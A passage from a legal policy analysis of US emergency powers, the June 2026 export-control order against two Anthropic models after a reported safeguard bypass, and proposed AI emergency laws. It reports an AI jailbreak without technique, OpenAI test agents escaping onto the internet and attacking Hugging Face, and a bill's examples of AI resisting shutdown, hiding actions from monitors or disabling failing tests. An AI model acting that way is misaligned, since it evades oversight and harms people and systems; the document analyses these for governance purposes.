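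The Court held, by seven votes to two, that the House had acted unconstitutionally. The House's resolution changed the legal rights of people outside Congress, so it was legislation. The Constitution allows Congress to legislate only if both chambers pass the same text and present it to the President, who may veto it. Congress had validly given the Attorney General the power to suspend deportations, and it could overturn his decisions only by following that same procedure.

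Justice White noted in dissent that nearly 200 statutes contained a legislative veto, and argued that Congress had often granted broad powers only because it could check their use. Without the veto, he said, Congress would have to write impossibly detailed laws or hand over its authority with little control. His objection is especially strong for emergency powers, which usually have to be broad. The majority replied that a procedure could be convenient and still be unconstitutional.

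*Chadha* concerned a veto by one chamber, but its reasoning also rules out ending an emergency by concurrent resolution, which both chambers pass without sending it to the President. A joint resolution goes to the President and becomes law if the President signs it. If the President vetoes it, Congress needs two-thirds of the votes in each chamber to override. When all 100 senators vote, 34 are enough to keep the emergency in force, even if the other 66 and the entire House want to end it.

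### The National Emergencies Act after *Chadha*

Congress passed the National Emergencies Act to restrain presidents who left emergencies in force indefinitely. As Elsea and colleagues explain, the original Act let Congress end an emergency by concurrent resolution. In 1985, Congress replaced this with a joint resolution to keep the Act constitutional after *Chadha*. Because the President can veto a joint resolution, he or she can now block attempts by Congress to end an emergency he or she declared.

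The President must also send Congress the rules and regulations that carry out the emergency powers, and report every six months on what the emergency has cost. Each chamber is supposed to meet every six months to consider a vote on ending the emergency, but neither did so under that deadline before 2019. The Act does not define an emergency or require the President to make any particular findings.

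In September 2019, 34 of the 62 emergencies that presidents had declared under the Act were still in force, according to the Brennan Center for Justice. Elsea and colleagues counted 36 in July 2020, and by 2025 the number had passed 40. The emergencies that had ended by 2019 had lasted an average of 9.6 years. The oldest still in force, declared during the 1979 hostage crisis, blocks Iranian government property.

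These figures make many of the emergencies look more alarming than they are. All but five of those declared by 2019 cited a statute that lets the President freeze foreign assets and block transactions, and many members of Congress may be happy for those sanctions to continue. But presidents have had little need to find out whether Congress supports an emergency, because it also stays in force when Congress opposes it but lacks the votes to override a veto.

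The record of attempts to end emergencies shows how much depends on the President:

- **The southern border, 2019.** President Trump declared an emergency to obtain money for a border wall after Congress had refused it. Both chambers voted to end the emergency in the spring and again in September, and he vetoed both resolutions. In March the House voted 248 to 181 to override, which was 38 votes short.
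- **COVID-19, 2023.** Both chambers voted to end the national emergency, and President Biden signed the resolution in April. This was the first time Congress had ended an emergency under the Act, but the White House had already planned to end it in May.
- **Energy, 2025.** President Trump declared an energy emergency on his first day back in office. In February, the Senate rejected a resolution to end it by 52 votes to 47.
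- **Tariffs, 2025.** In April, the Senate voted 51 to 48 to end the emergency behind new tariffs on Canadian goods, and in October it passed three more resolutions against tariff emergencies.

The Act tries to guarantee a vote by setting deadlines, counted in calendar days, for committees and then for the full chamber. A majority that doesn't want to hold the vote can still avoid it. In March 2025, the House majority avoided a vote on the Canadian tariffs by adopting a rule that the remaining days of that year's session would not count toward the deadlines.

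Kranz concludes that emergencies are nearly impossible to end without the President's cooperation, and quotes Justice Gorsuch's description of the process as "a one-way ratchet". Congress can grant a power by a simple majority in each chamber if the President agrees, but it needs two-thirds of each to take the power back over the President's objection.

### Whether notice without a vote is worth having

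Notice can still help by making other kinds of pressure possible. Inhofe could not question the legal basis for Jaczko's powers until his staff learned that Jaczko was said to be using them. Once they knew, the senator wrote and had a reply within five days. Investigators examined the question, and a House committee received their report at a July 2012 hearing on the NRC. Congress then changed the law. Prompt notice would have let this process begin more than two weeks earlier.

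Committees can also use their control over money. The President can easily veto a resolution to end an emergency, but vetoing a spending bill also blocks its funds. Congress passed the NRC's notice clause this way, despite the chairman's opposition. This pressure works best against measures that cost the government a lot. An order telling a company to stop selling a product costs the agency almost nothing to keep in force, so legislators would have to forbid the agency to spend money on enforcement, or threaten something else it wants.

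Having to notify Congress may also affect an official's decision before anyone there reads the notice. An official who must sign an explanation and defend it at a hearing has more reason to check the evidence, and cannot easily claim later that someone else made the decision. This effect is plausible but hard to measure, because officials send no notice when they decide against issuing an order.

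Sceptics can point to the National Emergencies Act, under which Congress received notices and reports for four decades without holding the reviews that the Act required. Notices can also contain very little information, as with the one-sentence renewal of the opioid emergency. Hearings often come late. The July 2012 hearing took place 14 months after the NRC had stopped monitoring Fukushima, and after Jaczko had left the agency.

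Notice to Congress can even strengthen the executive's position in court. In *Dames & Moore v. Regan* (1981), the Supreme Court upheld the suspension of Americans' legal claims against Iran partly because Congress had long known that presidents settled such claims and had not objected. If Congress ignores a series of notices, government lawyers may argue that it has accepted the practice.

As the sceptics argue, notice rarely ends an emergency that the President wants to keep. It is more useful against an agency official, who needs the committees' goodwill and may not have the President's full support. Its value also depends heavily on what the official has to write. If the official must explain the evidence, as the NRC's chairman must explain the circumstances, a committee can check that explanation against other sources. Section 319 lets the Secretary meet the notice requirement without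 supplying any evidence.

### Ending emergencies unless Congress approves them

Some reformers want to reverse the default so that emergencies end unless Congress approves them. Senator Mike Lee's ARTICLE ONE Act, proposed in 2019, would end a national emergency after 30 days without that approval and require it again for each yearly renewal. *Chadha* does not prevent this, because Congress can pass a law granting a power for only 30 days and later pass another extending it.

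Under the present Act, opponents must win two-thirds of both chambers to end an emergency if the President vetoes their resolution. Under Lee's proposal, the President would need a majority in both chambers to continue the emergency, so opponents could end it with a majority in just one. The President could still act immediately, without waiting for the vote.

The main objection is that emergency powers could lapse during a real emergency because Congress was deadlocked over something else. Legislators might also demand unrelated concessions for their votes. Supporters can answer that both chambers have passed urgent laws within days when they agreed on the danger, and that a President who cannot persuade a majority after a month probably should not govern by emergency powers. That answer is less convincing when the danger is technical or develops slowly, because the evidence may still be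 incomplete after 30 days.

Approval can become routine too, as it did when Congress kept extending the fentanyl ban in spending bills. An executive may also try to avoid the vote by declaring the same emergency again. In Wisconsin, where a governor's state of emergency ends after 60 days unless the legislature extends it, Governor Tony Evers issued several declarations for COVID-19. The state's supreme court ruled in 2021 that he could not use repeated declarations to get around the 60-day limit.

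Lee's bill also left out emergencies that rely only on the foreign sanctions statute, which are most of those in force. The exception would spare Congress dozens of votes on sanctions that few members oppose, but it would leave the longest-running emergencies largely unchanged.

A vote makes more sense for a broad declaration than for an order against one company. Elected legislators are well placed to decide whether a pandemic justifies suspending ordinary rules across the country, because that is a political question as well as a scientific one. But whether Corvane's headbands or another firm's charger caused eleven seizures is a question of evidence. If the order depended on a vote, Corvane would have to persuade 535 members of Congress, and the outcome might depend more on lobbying than on the technical evidence. A hearing before an impartial judge would suit that dispute better, with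 prompt notice to Congress so that it could see whether officials were using the power as it had intended.

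## The June 2026 order against two Anthropic models

In June 2026, the Commerce Department restricted two of Anthropic's AI models, and within hours the company had withdrawn both from all customers worldwide. The controls lasted 18 days. Commerce imposed them under export law, which Congress designed to keep sensitive goods and know-how away from foreign adversaries. The department had no emergency statute written for AI.

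### From release to withdrawal

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026. Both are versions of the same underlying model, which is unusually good at finding and exploiting flaws in software. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company gave Mythos 5, which has fewer safeguards, only to a few trusted partners for defensive security work. It offered Fable 5 to the public, with much stronger safeguards against misuse in cyberattacks.

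On Thursday evening, Amazon told administration officials that its researchers had found a way around some of Fable 5's safeguards. Amazon is a major investor in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power. At least five other companies also called officials that evening or the next morning, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026). Officials spent hours on Friday trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. A source at the company told Axios that the government called at 1 p.m. and gave it 90 minutes to take both models down, citing a national security threat without giving details.

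The formal letter arrived at 5:21 p.m. In it, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick required Anthropic to obtain a licence before giving any foreign national access to either model, and threatened criminal and civil penalties, according to News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), a reprint of Bloomberg's report. The requirement covered foreign nationals worldwide, including those in the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees. It did not restrict American citizens, but Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality in real time, so it cut everyone off. Fable 5's users had lost access by about 10 p.m.

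### Two accounts of the danger

David Sacks, the former White House AI czar, gave the government's account the next day. He said that a trusted partner of both Anthropic and the government had found the weakness, and that the administration had asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix it or withdraw the model. According to Fortune's *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (2026), Sacks said Amodei refused and the administration then acted reluctantly. Sacks also denied any link to Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon, which had labelled the company a supply-chain risk earlier in the year. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) quotes Sacks as saying that the bypass made possible the "operability of a cyber weapon".

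Officials disagreed about what would end the restriction. Sacks wanted it lifted once Anthropic had fixed the flaw, according to Tom's Hardware's *Trump adviser David Sacks says Anthropic refused to fix Fable 5 jailbreak*. But an official quoted in Axios' *Trump admin blocks foreign access to Anthropic's most powerful AI* (2026) said the model had to stay locked down until the government had strengthened its own defences, perhaps within weeks. On that view, Anthropic could do little to end the restriction sooner, even by fixing the flaw completely.

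In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), Anthropic described the weakness as narrow. The company said the demonstration it had reviewed turned up a few minor, previously known software flaws that other public models could also find. Government and private testers had spent thousands of hours on Fable 5's safeguards without finding a way to bypass them broadly. Anthropic doubted that any developer could make a model fully resistant to such attacks, and argued that applying the government's standard across the industry would halt almost every new release.

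Anthropic later reported that several less capable models, including some from competitors, had reproduced the results in Amazon's report. Katie Moussouris, who runs the security firm Luta Security and had seen the report at Anthropic's request, told Axios that the government's response was out of proportion to it. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic’s AI Model Suspension Vexes Its Cyber, Tech Customers* reported that more than a hundred cyber and technology executives had asked the administration to lift the ban, arguing that it had taken the best models away from network defenders.

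If weaker models could do the same work, Amazon's results did not by themselves add much danger. The government's better argument is that Fable 5's safeguards restrict a more capable model than any other company's, so a small gap in them is some evidence that an attacker could find a larger one. An official told Axios that other companies' models did not reach Mythos's level, which would explain why Commerce did not act against them. Anthropic replied that it deliberately sets its filters to block many requests that are probably harmless. Someone who gets some of those requests through may still be far from the dangerous abilities. Outsiders could not judge who was right, because the government released no technical assessment.

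### Eighteen days of private talks

Anthropic's technical staff met Commerce Department officials on 15 June, and Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* described the talks that followed as intense and daily. On 26 June, Lutnick wrote that appropriate safeguards were in place for certain trusted partners to use Mythos 5. The licence requirement no longer applied to the organisations on an attached list, their foreign employees or Anthropic's own foreign employees, according to the terms quoted in Tech Policy Press' *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos But Major Questions Remain*. Lutnick's letter also referred to Anthropic's commitment to work with the government on "protocols and standards and releases" but did not elaborate, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026).

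Meanwhile, Anthropic trained a new filter that blocks the technique in Amazon's report more than 99% of the time but also blocks more harmless requests during ordinary coding. According to Anthropic, researchers at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's model-testing body, examined both the old and the new safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. If Anthropic has fairly reported their view of the old safeguards, that view is hard to reconcile with the department's decision to restrict the model, though officials may have had other evidence.

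Lutnick lifted the controls on 30 June, and Anthropic restored access to Fable 5 the next day. Spencer Fane, a law firm that represented one of Anthropic's customers, lists the commitments in Lutnick's letter in *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026). Anthropic agreed to look for and address security risks, to work with the government on standards for current and future releases, and to report malicious activity. Lutnick reserved the right to reimpose the licence requirement if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its commitments.

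Anthropic negotiated its terms in private, and its customers and competitors still do not know exactly what it promised. The NRC, by contrast, discussed the restart of Peach Bottom at public meetings.

### How export law reached one company

The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the Commerce Department control exports of civilian goods, software and technology that could also have military uses. The department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) does this mainly through published regulations. It can also send a single company what lawyers call an "is informed" letter, which notifies the company that a particular export now needs a licence. The letter takes effect without notice and comment, and BIS does not normally publish it.

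BIS has sent such letters fairly regularly to makers of semiconductors and chip-making equipment, usually about sales to particular customers in China. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* notes that they often precede broader public restrictions. The June letter was far broader, covering every foreign national in the world. Rozenshtein identifies it as the first use of export controls to restrict access to an AI model.

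Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* identifies two legal bases in the letter. One is the Bureau of Industry and Security's regulation *Restrictions on exports, reexports, and transfers (in-country) to certain military-intelligence end uses*, which lets the bureau require a licence when there is an "unacceptable risk" that an item will reach military intelligence services in listed countries, including China, Russia and Iran. Lutnick cited that risk, according to the Reuters report in Miami Herald's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*. But his letter required a licence for a nurse in Canada as well as for a Russian intelligence officer. The government could answer that spies use false names and intermediaries, so a ban limited to listed countries would be easy to evade. Commerce needed an argument like this to justify going further,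 because Anthropic was already blocking access from adversary countries.

The other basis is section 4817 of title 50, which authorises "interim controls" on emerging technologies essential to national security. The text on FindLaw expressly allows Commerce to impose these controls by informing a person that they need a licence. But the section applies to technology that the government has identified through an interagency process with a notice and comment period. In Office of Rep. Liccardo's *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls* (2026), four members of the House, two from each party, asked Lutnick whether he had followed that process or claimed authority to bypass it.

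Jeffrey Kessler, who heads BIS, later told a House committee that there had been no interagency review and that the law did not require one, according to S&P Global (2026). His legal position is easier to defend under the military-intelligence regulation, which does not mention such a review. If Commerce had to rely on section 4817 alone, the missing review would be a serious problem.

### Whether using a hosted model is an export

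When a company releases controlled technology to a foreign national inside the United States, US export regulations treat the release as an export to that person's home country, known as a "deemed export". A foreign engineer at Anthropic who works directly with a model's weights has probably received technology in this sense. Someone who asks Fable 5 a question receives only an answer, not the weights.

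Harvard Law Review doubts that such access counts as a release. BIS said in 2016 that potential access to technology is not a release if it does not reveal the technology, and it has treated cloud computing as a service outside the regulations. The deemed-export rule also excludes object code, the form of a program that a computer runs, although engineers can sometimes reconstruct the human-readable source code from it. Rozenshtein adds that in January the House passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access, which suggests its supporters thought existing law did not go that far.

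One argument for the government relies on distillation, in which a developer asks a model a huge number of questions and trains its own model on the answers. Anthropic has itself complained that foreign laboratories copy its models' abilities this way. Users with access to a model can therefore copy some of what makes it valuable, but the process is laborious and few attempt it.

A more promising argument is that some answers are themselves technology. The regulations define technology to include information necessary to develop or use a controlled item, and a model's answer could help someone build a controlled cyberweapon. The user receives the answer, so it has clearly been released. But this argument would justify controlling only dangerous answers, and Fable 5 mostly gives harmless ones. As Rozenshtein points out, justifying a ban on all foreign access would then require showing that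 Anthropic's filters could not be trusted to stop the dangerous answers, which the two sides disputed.

Nationality was also a poor guide to who posed a danger. An American criminal could exploit a weakness in Fable 5 as easily as a foreign criminal could. If Anthropic could have verified nationality on 12 June, it could have kept the model open to every American without repairing the weakness. The order also risked keeping some of the company's own researchers from the model they needed to fix.

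### The Legion LegalTech suit

The first legal challenge came from Legion LegalTech, an American company that had built its platform on Fable 5 and sued the government on 23 June in federal court in Washington. It claimed "immediate, irreparable, and existential" harm and asked a judge to cancel the order, according to The Next Web's *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (2026). Anthropic had stronger reasons to negotiate, because it had filed confidentially to sell shares to the public a few weeks earlier and a long court fight would have kept its newest products off the market.

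MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US* (2026) reported Legion's argument that Commerce had exceeded its authority under both the Export Control Reform Act and the International Emergency Economic Powers Act. Rasser's *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* (2026) adds that Legion invoked the major questions doctrine, which requires Congress to grant such far-reaching powers clearly. The same doctrine counted against the eviction moratorium.

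Legion had little choice but to challenge the government's authority directly. The Export Control Reform Act exempts the department's decisions from the Administrative Procedure Act's main requirements for rules and hearings, and from its chapter on judicial review, according to the text published by GovInfo. A challenger therefore cannot bring the usual claim that a decision was arbitrary and capricious. It can still argue that officials exceeded their legal powers or violated the Constitution, but courts apply a demanding standard to such claims.

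Legion dropped the case after Anthropic restored access, according to Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*. The court therefore did not rule on whether using a hosted model is an export, and Commerce could make the same claim again.

### Emergency economic and defence production powers

The International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA) is the sanctions statute behind most of the national emergencies now in force. After declaring an emergency over a foreign threat, the President can block or regulate transactions involving property in which a foreign country or national has an interest. American sanctions on Russia already cover some cloud services, so a President could plausibly bar named foreign users from an American model, but IEEPA would be a weak basis for stopping an American company from serving Americans. Harvard Law Review also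 considered an existing emergency declaration about communications technology, but found it a poor fit because the declaration concerns foreign products entering the United States.

The Berman Amendment to IEEPA also forbids restrictions on "informational materials" such as books and films, and Fable 5's answers arguably qualify. According to Harvard Law Review, the export regulations have no such limit. But section 4817 prohibits Commerce from controlling technology described in the same part of IEEPA, so the limit may also apply to the June letter, at least where Lutnick relied on that section.

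In February 2026, the Supreme Court ruled in *Learning Resources v. Trump* that IEEPA does not let the President impose tariffs. The majority held that a power to "regulate" imports does not include a power to tax them, and three of its six justices also relied on the major questions doctrine. The ruling leaves sanctions largely unaffected, because the statute expressly mentions blocking transactions, but it would make IEEPA harder for a President to use as a general licensing law for AI.

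The Defense Production Act of 1950 lets the President allocate materials and facilities, collect information about industry, and require companies to prioritise contracts needed for national defence. President Biden used it in 2023 to require developers of the largest models to report on their training and safety tests, under an executive order that President Trump later revoked. The Act is a reasonable basis for demanding information or priority access to computers, but it has no procedure for suspending a dangerous product. An official could argue that keeping a model from the public "allocates" it to national defence, but that would stretch a law intended to get things made and delivered.

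### Finding, time limit, review and notice

The military-intelligence regulation required Commerce to find an unacceptable risk, and Lutnick stated that finding in the letter. He did not give the facts behind it or identify which military uses the models made possible. Anthropic said it had received only verbal evidence of the weakness. An NRC order would have had to describe the hazard, so the company would know what it had to disprove.

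The order took effect immediately and had no expiry date, so no official would have had to make a new finding to keep it in force. Lutnick imposed it "until further notice", and HEAL Security's *U.S. Commerce Dept Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic’s Claude Mythos 5* reported that it would last until BIS revised or rescinded it.

The letter explained how Anthropic could apply for licences, but applying did not give the company a hearing on whether the order was justified. Under the regulation that Lutnick cited, officials review such applications with a presumption of denial. In practice, the company had its chance to respond in private talks with the department that had issued the order. Under the NRC's procedure, a panel of judges would probably have ruled on the order's immediate effect within the 18 days.

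Commerce also had no duty to tell Congress promptly. The President must notify two committees before amending the export regulations, but a letter to one company does not amend them. Otherwise, the department must send Congress an annual report and, at least every 180 days, a report on its controls over emerging technologies. The four House members who wrote to Lutnick on 18 June were relying on press accounts and conversations with experts. They asked for the factual basis of the order, the criteria for lifting it and the name of whoever would decide. Kessler answered questions at the committee hearing only after the controls had ended.

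The order still ended much sooner than the Peach Bottom shutdown or the orders for the Campbell power plant. Rozenshtein wrote in the order's first days that both sides wanted a quick settlement, because a long ban could shake confidence in the American AI industry. Anthropic also had a valuation of more than $900 billion and prominent customers who complained loudly. A small developer would have had the same legal position but much less bargaining power.

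### Was there a better way to act quickly?

Commerce acted less than a day after Amazon's call, whereas ordinary rulemaking would have taken months at best. Senior officials described the export controls as a last resort after hours of asking Anthropic to cooperate. Loveless, in *Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension*, sets out the case that a sweeping suspension was the cautious choice because officials could stop the foreign access first and settle the technical merits later. *Legal Considerations* makes a related point about the available tools. Just Security argues that Commerce may have no option except private directives to one company at a time unless the government is willing to consider wider safety rules for AI.

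This is a good defence of the first night's action but a weaker one of the following 18 days. Courts have long let officials act before a hearing when the danger is serious, and a regulator that believed Sacks's description of the weakness could not reasonably have waited for public comments. Officials also had reason to keep the technique secret until Anthropic repaired the flaw, but they could have explained their legal authority and their criteria for lifting the order without helping an attacker.

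Rozenshtein accepts that export law offered a plausible basis for the order, but objects mainly that the letter contained no standards and depended on disputed facts. Frazier (2026), in *Trump Administration Veers from the Rule of Law*, published by the libertarian Cato Institute, goes further, arguing that people should know the rules that bind them, be able to comply in advance, and face only officials with clear authority. The public learned of this order from Anthropic, not the government. A source close to the company told Axios that Anthropic had notified officials of the planned release several times and that they had not objected.

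Frazier also argues that like cases should be treated alike, so Commerce should have written to other developers whose models have advanced cyber abilities. This objection fails if Mythos was more dangerous than its rivals, as officials maintained. But a published threshold would have let other developers check that claim and see how close their own models were to crossing it.

Other critics focused on the use of export controls and the way the government gathered its evidence. The Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets* argues that export controls work by targeting defined uses, such as developing a weapon, and are badly suited to withdrawing a whole service. Rasser is troubled that a private warning from another company's chief executive to a cabinet secretary prompted the shutdown, with no independent validation on the public record. Both call on Congress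 to write a narrower emergency power for AI.

Some critics suspected the order was retaliation over the Pentagon dispute. The timing and narrow target make that suspicion understandable but do not prove it, since Amazon's report also explains both. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* strongly criticizes the administration but concedes that the order may have been legitimate and that another administration might have acted similarly. Even Anthropic said the government should be able to block unsafe releases through a transparent statutory process.

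### The executive order and voluntary testing

On 2 June, ten days before Lutnick's letter, President Trump signed an executive order on testing advanced models. It directed agencies to develop a framework under which developers could voluntarily give the government access to a model for up to 30 days before release. The National Security Agency would use classified tests to decide which models counted as "covered frontier models". The order states that nothing in the relevant section authorises a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement".

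The June letter is legally compatible with that assurance, though many commentators saw it as a breach. The disclaimer limits what the executive order authorises, not the powers Congress has given Commerce in other laws. The President also could not have used the order to create a new power to ban models, because that would need a statute. But a company will find it harder to refuse a request to delay a release when officials have just shown what they can do to companies that refuse.

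On 26 June, with the controls on Anthropic still in force, OpenAI limited its new GPT-5.6 model to a small group of partners at the government's request. By 8 July, the administration had approved a broad launch, according to an Axios report cited by the Center for American Progress. The Center describes the result as licensing in all but name, and the law firm Spencer Fane calls the voluntary framework "coercive in practice". OpenAI presented the delay as part of its continuing work with the government, and nobody has shown that it would have refused the request without the Anthropic episode.

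The administration reportedly completed the framework in early August but did not publish it. In November, The Information reported that officials were still refusing to release information about it. Developers may therefore have agreed to conditions that the public cannot see. CAISI also tests models under agreements with several developers, but it has no authority to restrict the models.

As of December 2026, the executive order and the testing agreements allow officials to examine a model with its developer's consent and to ask for a delay or a repair, but do not authorise anyone to order a model's withdrawal. If a developer refuses, the government must rely on another law, as Commerce did in June.

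## Proposals for an emergency power over AI models

Advocates had already spent two years drafting an emergency statute for AI when the Commerce Department used export law against Anthropic in June 2026. Their proposals, and later ones from members of Congress and AI companies, differ most on whether officials may act before anyone has been harmed and on who must act to keep an order in force.

### The Center for AI Policy's model bills

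The Center for AI Policy, an advocacy group in Washington, announced its Responsible Advanced Artificial Intelligence Act in April 2024. It was a model bill, written for members of Congress to borrow from, and had no sponsor. According to the group's *Release* (2024), the bill would have created an agency to regulate advanced AI, with emergency powers against imminent threats. Developers of the most capable systems would have needed separate permits for their hardware, training runs, model weights and each deployment.

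*RTFB* (thezvi, 2024), by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, is a section-by-section review of a bill that would let the President declare an emergency for up to a year over a national security risk related to AI. Only Congress could extend the emergency. Officials could then suspend permits, seize model weights, limit access to hardware, or stop all frontier AI work with a general moratorium. They could also take any other action consistent with the Act that the agency's administrator thought necessary against "an imminent major security risk". They could act before anyone had been hurt. Anyone who ignored an emergency order and failed to take the steps within their power to comply would be guilty of a felony, punishable by 10 to 25 years in prison.

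Neil Chilson, head of AI policy at the Abundance Institute, called these powers "dictatorial" in Reason's *The Authoritarian Side of Effective Altruism Comes for AI*. He objected that the administrator could shut down the whole frontier AI industry for six months without asking anyone. Once the President declared an emergency, the administrator could also seize and destroy hardware and software, post guards at data centres, and direct federal law enforcement officers.

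Green-Lowe (2024), the Center's executive director, disputed the six months in *Letter to the Editor of Reason Magazine*, writing that the emergency powers would lapse after two months without presidential approval. The letter answers Chilson on duration but not on the larger point, since it confirms that one appointed official could start using the powers alone. Two months is also longer than the official would need to act alone. An administrator may have no time to consult the President before stopping a dangerous training run, but could do so within a day or two afterwards.

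Mowshowitz defended the emergency powers by asking what critics would want a President to do if an AI system imminently threatened human survival and Congress could not pass a law in time. Mowshowitz thought that the government could already stop such a project in practice, and disliked emergency powers even more when officials use them "anyway and call it something else". The Commerce Department's use of export law two years later fits that description fairly well. Mowshowitz also accepted that governments sometimes invent emergencies to escape the law, and relied on elections to restrain them.

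This is a good argument for a power to stop a dangerous system, but it does not show that officials need the power to stop every developer at once. After the Deepwater Horizon oil rig blew out in 2010, the Interior Department imposed a similarly broad ban on deepwater drilling for six months. As Perez recounts, a federal judge blocked the ban because the department had assumed that every deepwater rig was as dangerous as the one that failed. The department withdrew it and issued a second ban to the same effect. An appeals court held that this was not contempt, because the judge's order had covered only the first ban. A general moratorium on AI would invite the same objection, and a developer that defeated one in court might face another the next week.

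The Center's drafters anticipated some legal challenges. Their bill stated that Congress intended the agency to use "any and all of the methods described in this Act", which is the kind of clear authorisation that the Supreme Court found missing in the eviction case. Other clauses are harder to defend. A court could overturn a rule that tightened the bill's safety definitions or permit criteria only if the agency had exceeded its authority, or if clear and convincing evidence showed that overturning the rule would pose no major security risk. If Congress cancelled a rule, the agency could issue nearly the same one again after changing a single important threshold or consequence by 20%. Mowshowitz, who liked most of the bill, wanted that clause removed.

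The Center published a narrower model bill in April 2025. It exempted developers that spent less than $1 billion on training and required independent auditors to check a system before the government issued a deployment permit. Its emergency section also provided compensation for innocent parties (Center for AI Policy, 2025). Compensation would move the cost of a mistaken order from the company to taxpayers, and could also help customers such as Legion LegalTech. It would give officials a reason to check their evidence more carefully, but also to hesitate when the danger was real.

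### A thirty-day order and a separate evaluator

The Atlantic Council published its proposal in July 2026, soon after Anthropic restored access to Fable 5. The government would have to make a written finding of "broad, ongoing harm" before suspending public access to a model. The commerce and intelligence committees of both chambers would receive the finding within 48 hours. The order would expire after 30 days unless officials renewed it with new evidence. Section 319, the public health emergency law, does not require new evidence for renewal.

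Officials would also have to publish in advance which capabilities prompt a review, how to distinguish a flaw the developer can fix from a national security emergency, how much warning a company gets, and how it can appeal. The government could keep technical details of its tests secret, but not these criteria, because companies need to know them to plan.

The required finding is the weakest part of the proposal. If harm must be broad and ongoing, officials who learn that a model can help people make a pathogen could not act until someone had used one. In the phenformin case, a "substantial likelihood" of serious harm was enough. A similar test would suit AI better, because some of the harms that worry regulators most could not be reversed once they began.

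The proposal's main innovation is to separate the judgment that a model is dangerous from the power to restrict it. CAISI, the Commerce Department's model-testing body, would evaluate the model, and BIS, the department's export-control bureau, could restrict it only on the basis of a written finding from CAISI. An official who wanted to punish a company would need the agreement of technical staff who had examined the evidence. But the Secretary of Commerce oversees both bodies and could pressure the evaluators, so the separation would be weaker than the one between a regulator and a court.

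CAISI would also need more staff and money, and in July 2026 it had no confirmed director. The Atlantic Council warns that companies may stop sharing information with CAISI if their disclosures can lead to a shutdown. It therefore recommends review thresholds that do not depend on what companies volunteer.

### The AI Kill Switch Act

The *AI Kill Switch Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), introduced on 23 July 2026 by Representatives Ted Lieu (D-California) and Nathaniel Moran (R-Texas), would give the Secretary of Homeland Security emergency power over AI models. It covers AI systems developed with more than $100 million of computing power. It applies to companies that offer such a system to others through a hosted service or programming interface and earned at least $500 million from it in the previous year. The bill would not cover a company that only published a model's weights,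 though the Secretary would have to revise the bill's definitions every year and could change this.

The bill has two main parts. The first would require companies to maintain the technical ability to stop a model from running, cut off all users or particular accounts, and shut the system down. The second would let the Secretary, after consulting the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence, order a company to take such steps. The company would have to preserve the model's weights and operating records, warn users where practicable, and confirm that it had complied. It could face penalties of up to $20 million a day for violating the emergency provisions.

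Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026) describes a power to slow or shut down a system that "can cause catastrophic harm". The bill's text is narrower, because the Secretary must determine that a "covered incident" has already occurred. There are four kinds:

- The system sabotages or interferes with a lawful instruction to shut it down.
- The system does something its developer or operator did not intend, and this kills at least ten people or causes at least $100 million in damage.
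- The system hides a capability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism.
- The system escapes control, which includes pursuing a goal that its developer or operator did not intend.

The last of these is very broad. Read literally, it could cover a coding assistant that quietly disables a failing test so that its work appears finished. Yet the list leaves out a model that does exactly what a criminal asks, unless the result also counts as unintended conduct and causes enough deaths or damage. The Secretary could therefore act against a fairly minor malfunction but not against a newly discovered way to make a model design weapons.

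The bill also excludes events during structured testing. In July 2026, about 1,200 OpenAI agents (models that carry out tasks over many steps) were in an internal test of their hacking abilities. Perez describes how they broke out onto the open internet and 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Hugging Face stopped the intrusion without knowing who was behind it, and OpenAI traced it to its own agents four days later. Lieu cited unauthorised hacks by AI models as a reason to pass the bill within the year (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, *‘AI Kill Switch’ bill needs to be passed this year*, 2026). The government could argue that the test ended when the agents escaped, while OpenAI could argue that the whole episode was part of the test. The bill should settle that question, since developers are likely to see dangerous behaviour first in their own tests.

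A company would have 48 hours to ask the Secretary to reconsider an order, which would stay in force meanwhile. If the Secretary did not answer within five days, the request would count as refused. The company could also petition the D.C. Circuit within 60 days. The bill does not require the Secretary to give the company written reasons, so the company might have to challenge a decision without knowing the evidence behind it. The bill also sets no expiry date for the order. The Secretary would have to report to Congress on the incident and the order, but the bill sets no deadline for the report.

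An emergency order must be "proportionate to the nature and immediacy" of the incident. The bill requires the Secretary to consider whether a measure could disrupt critical infrastructure when writing the rules on shutdown capability, but not when issuing an emergency order. If hospitals or electricity companies depended on a model, shutting it down suddenly could be dangerous, just as suddenly withdrawing the diabetes drug phenformin could have harmed patients who relied on it.

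### Blueprints from companies and advocates

OpenAI published its blueprint for federal law on 2 June 2026. Khan (2026) examined it provision by provision in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, written for the Institute for Security and Technology, a policy research group. Under the blueprint, CAISI would have to evaluate each frontier model before release but could not block the release. If CAISI missed its deadline, the developer could release the model without waiting for the evaluation. Khan concludes that the requirement would be only as strong as CAISI's capacity to keep up with new models. Even if CAISI finished on time and found a grave danger, officials would need to act under another law.

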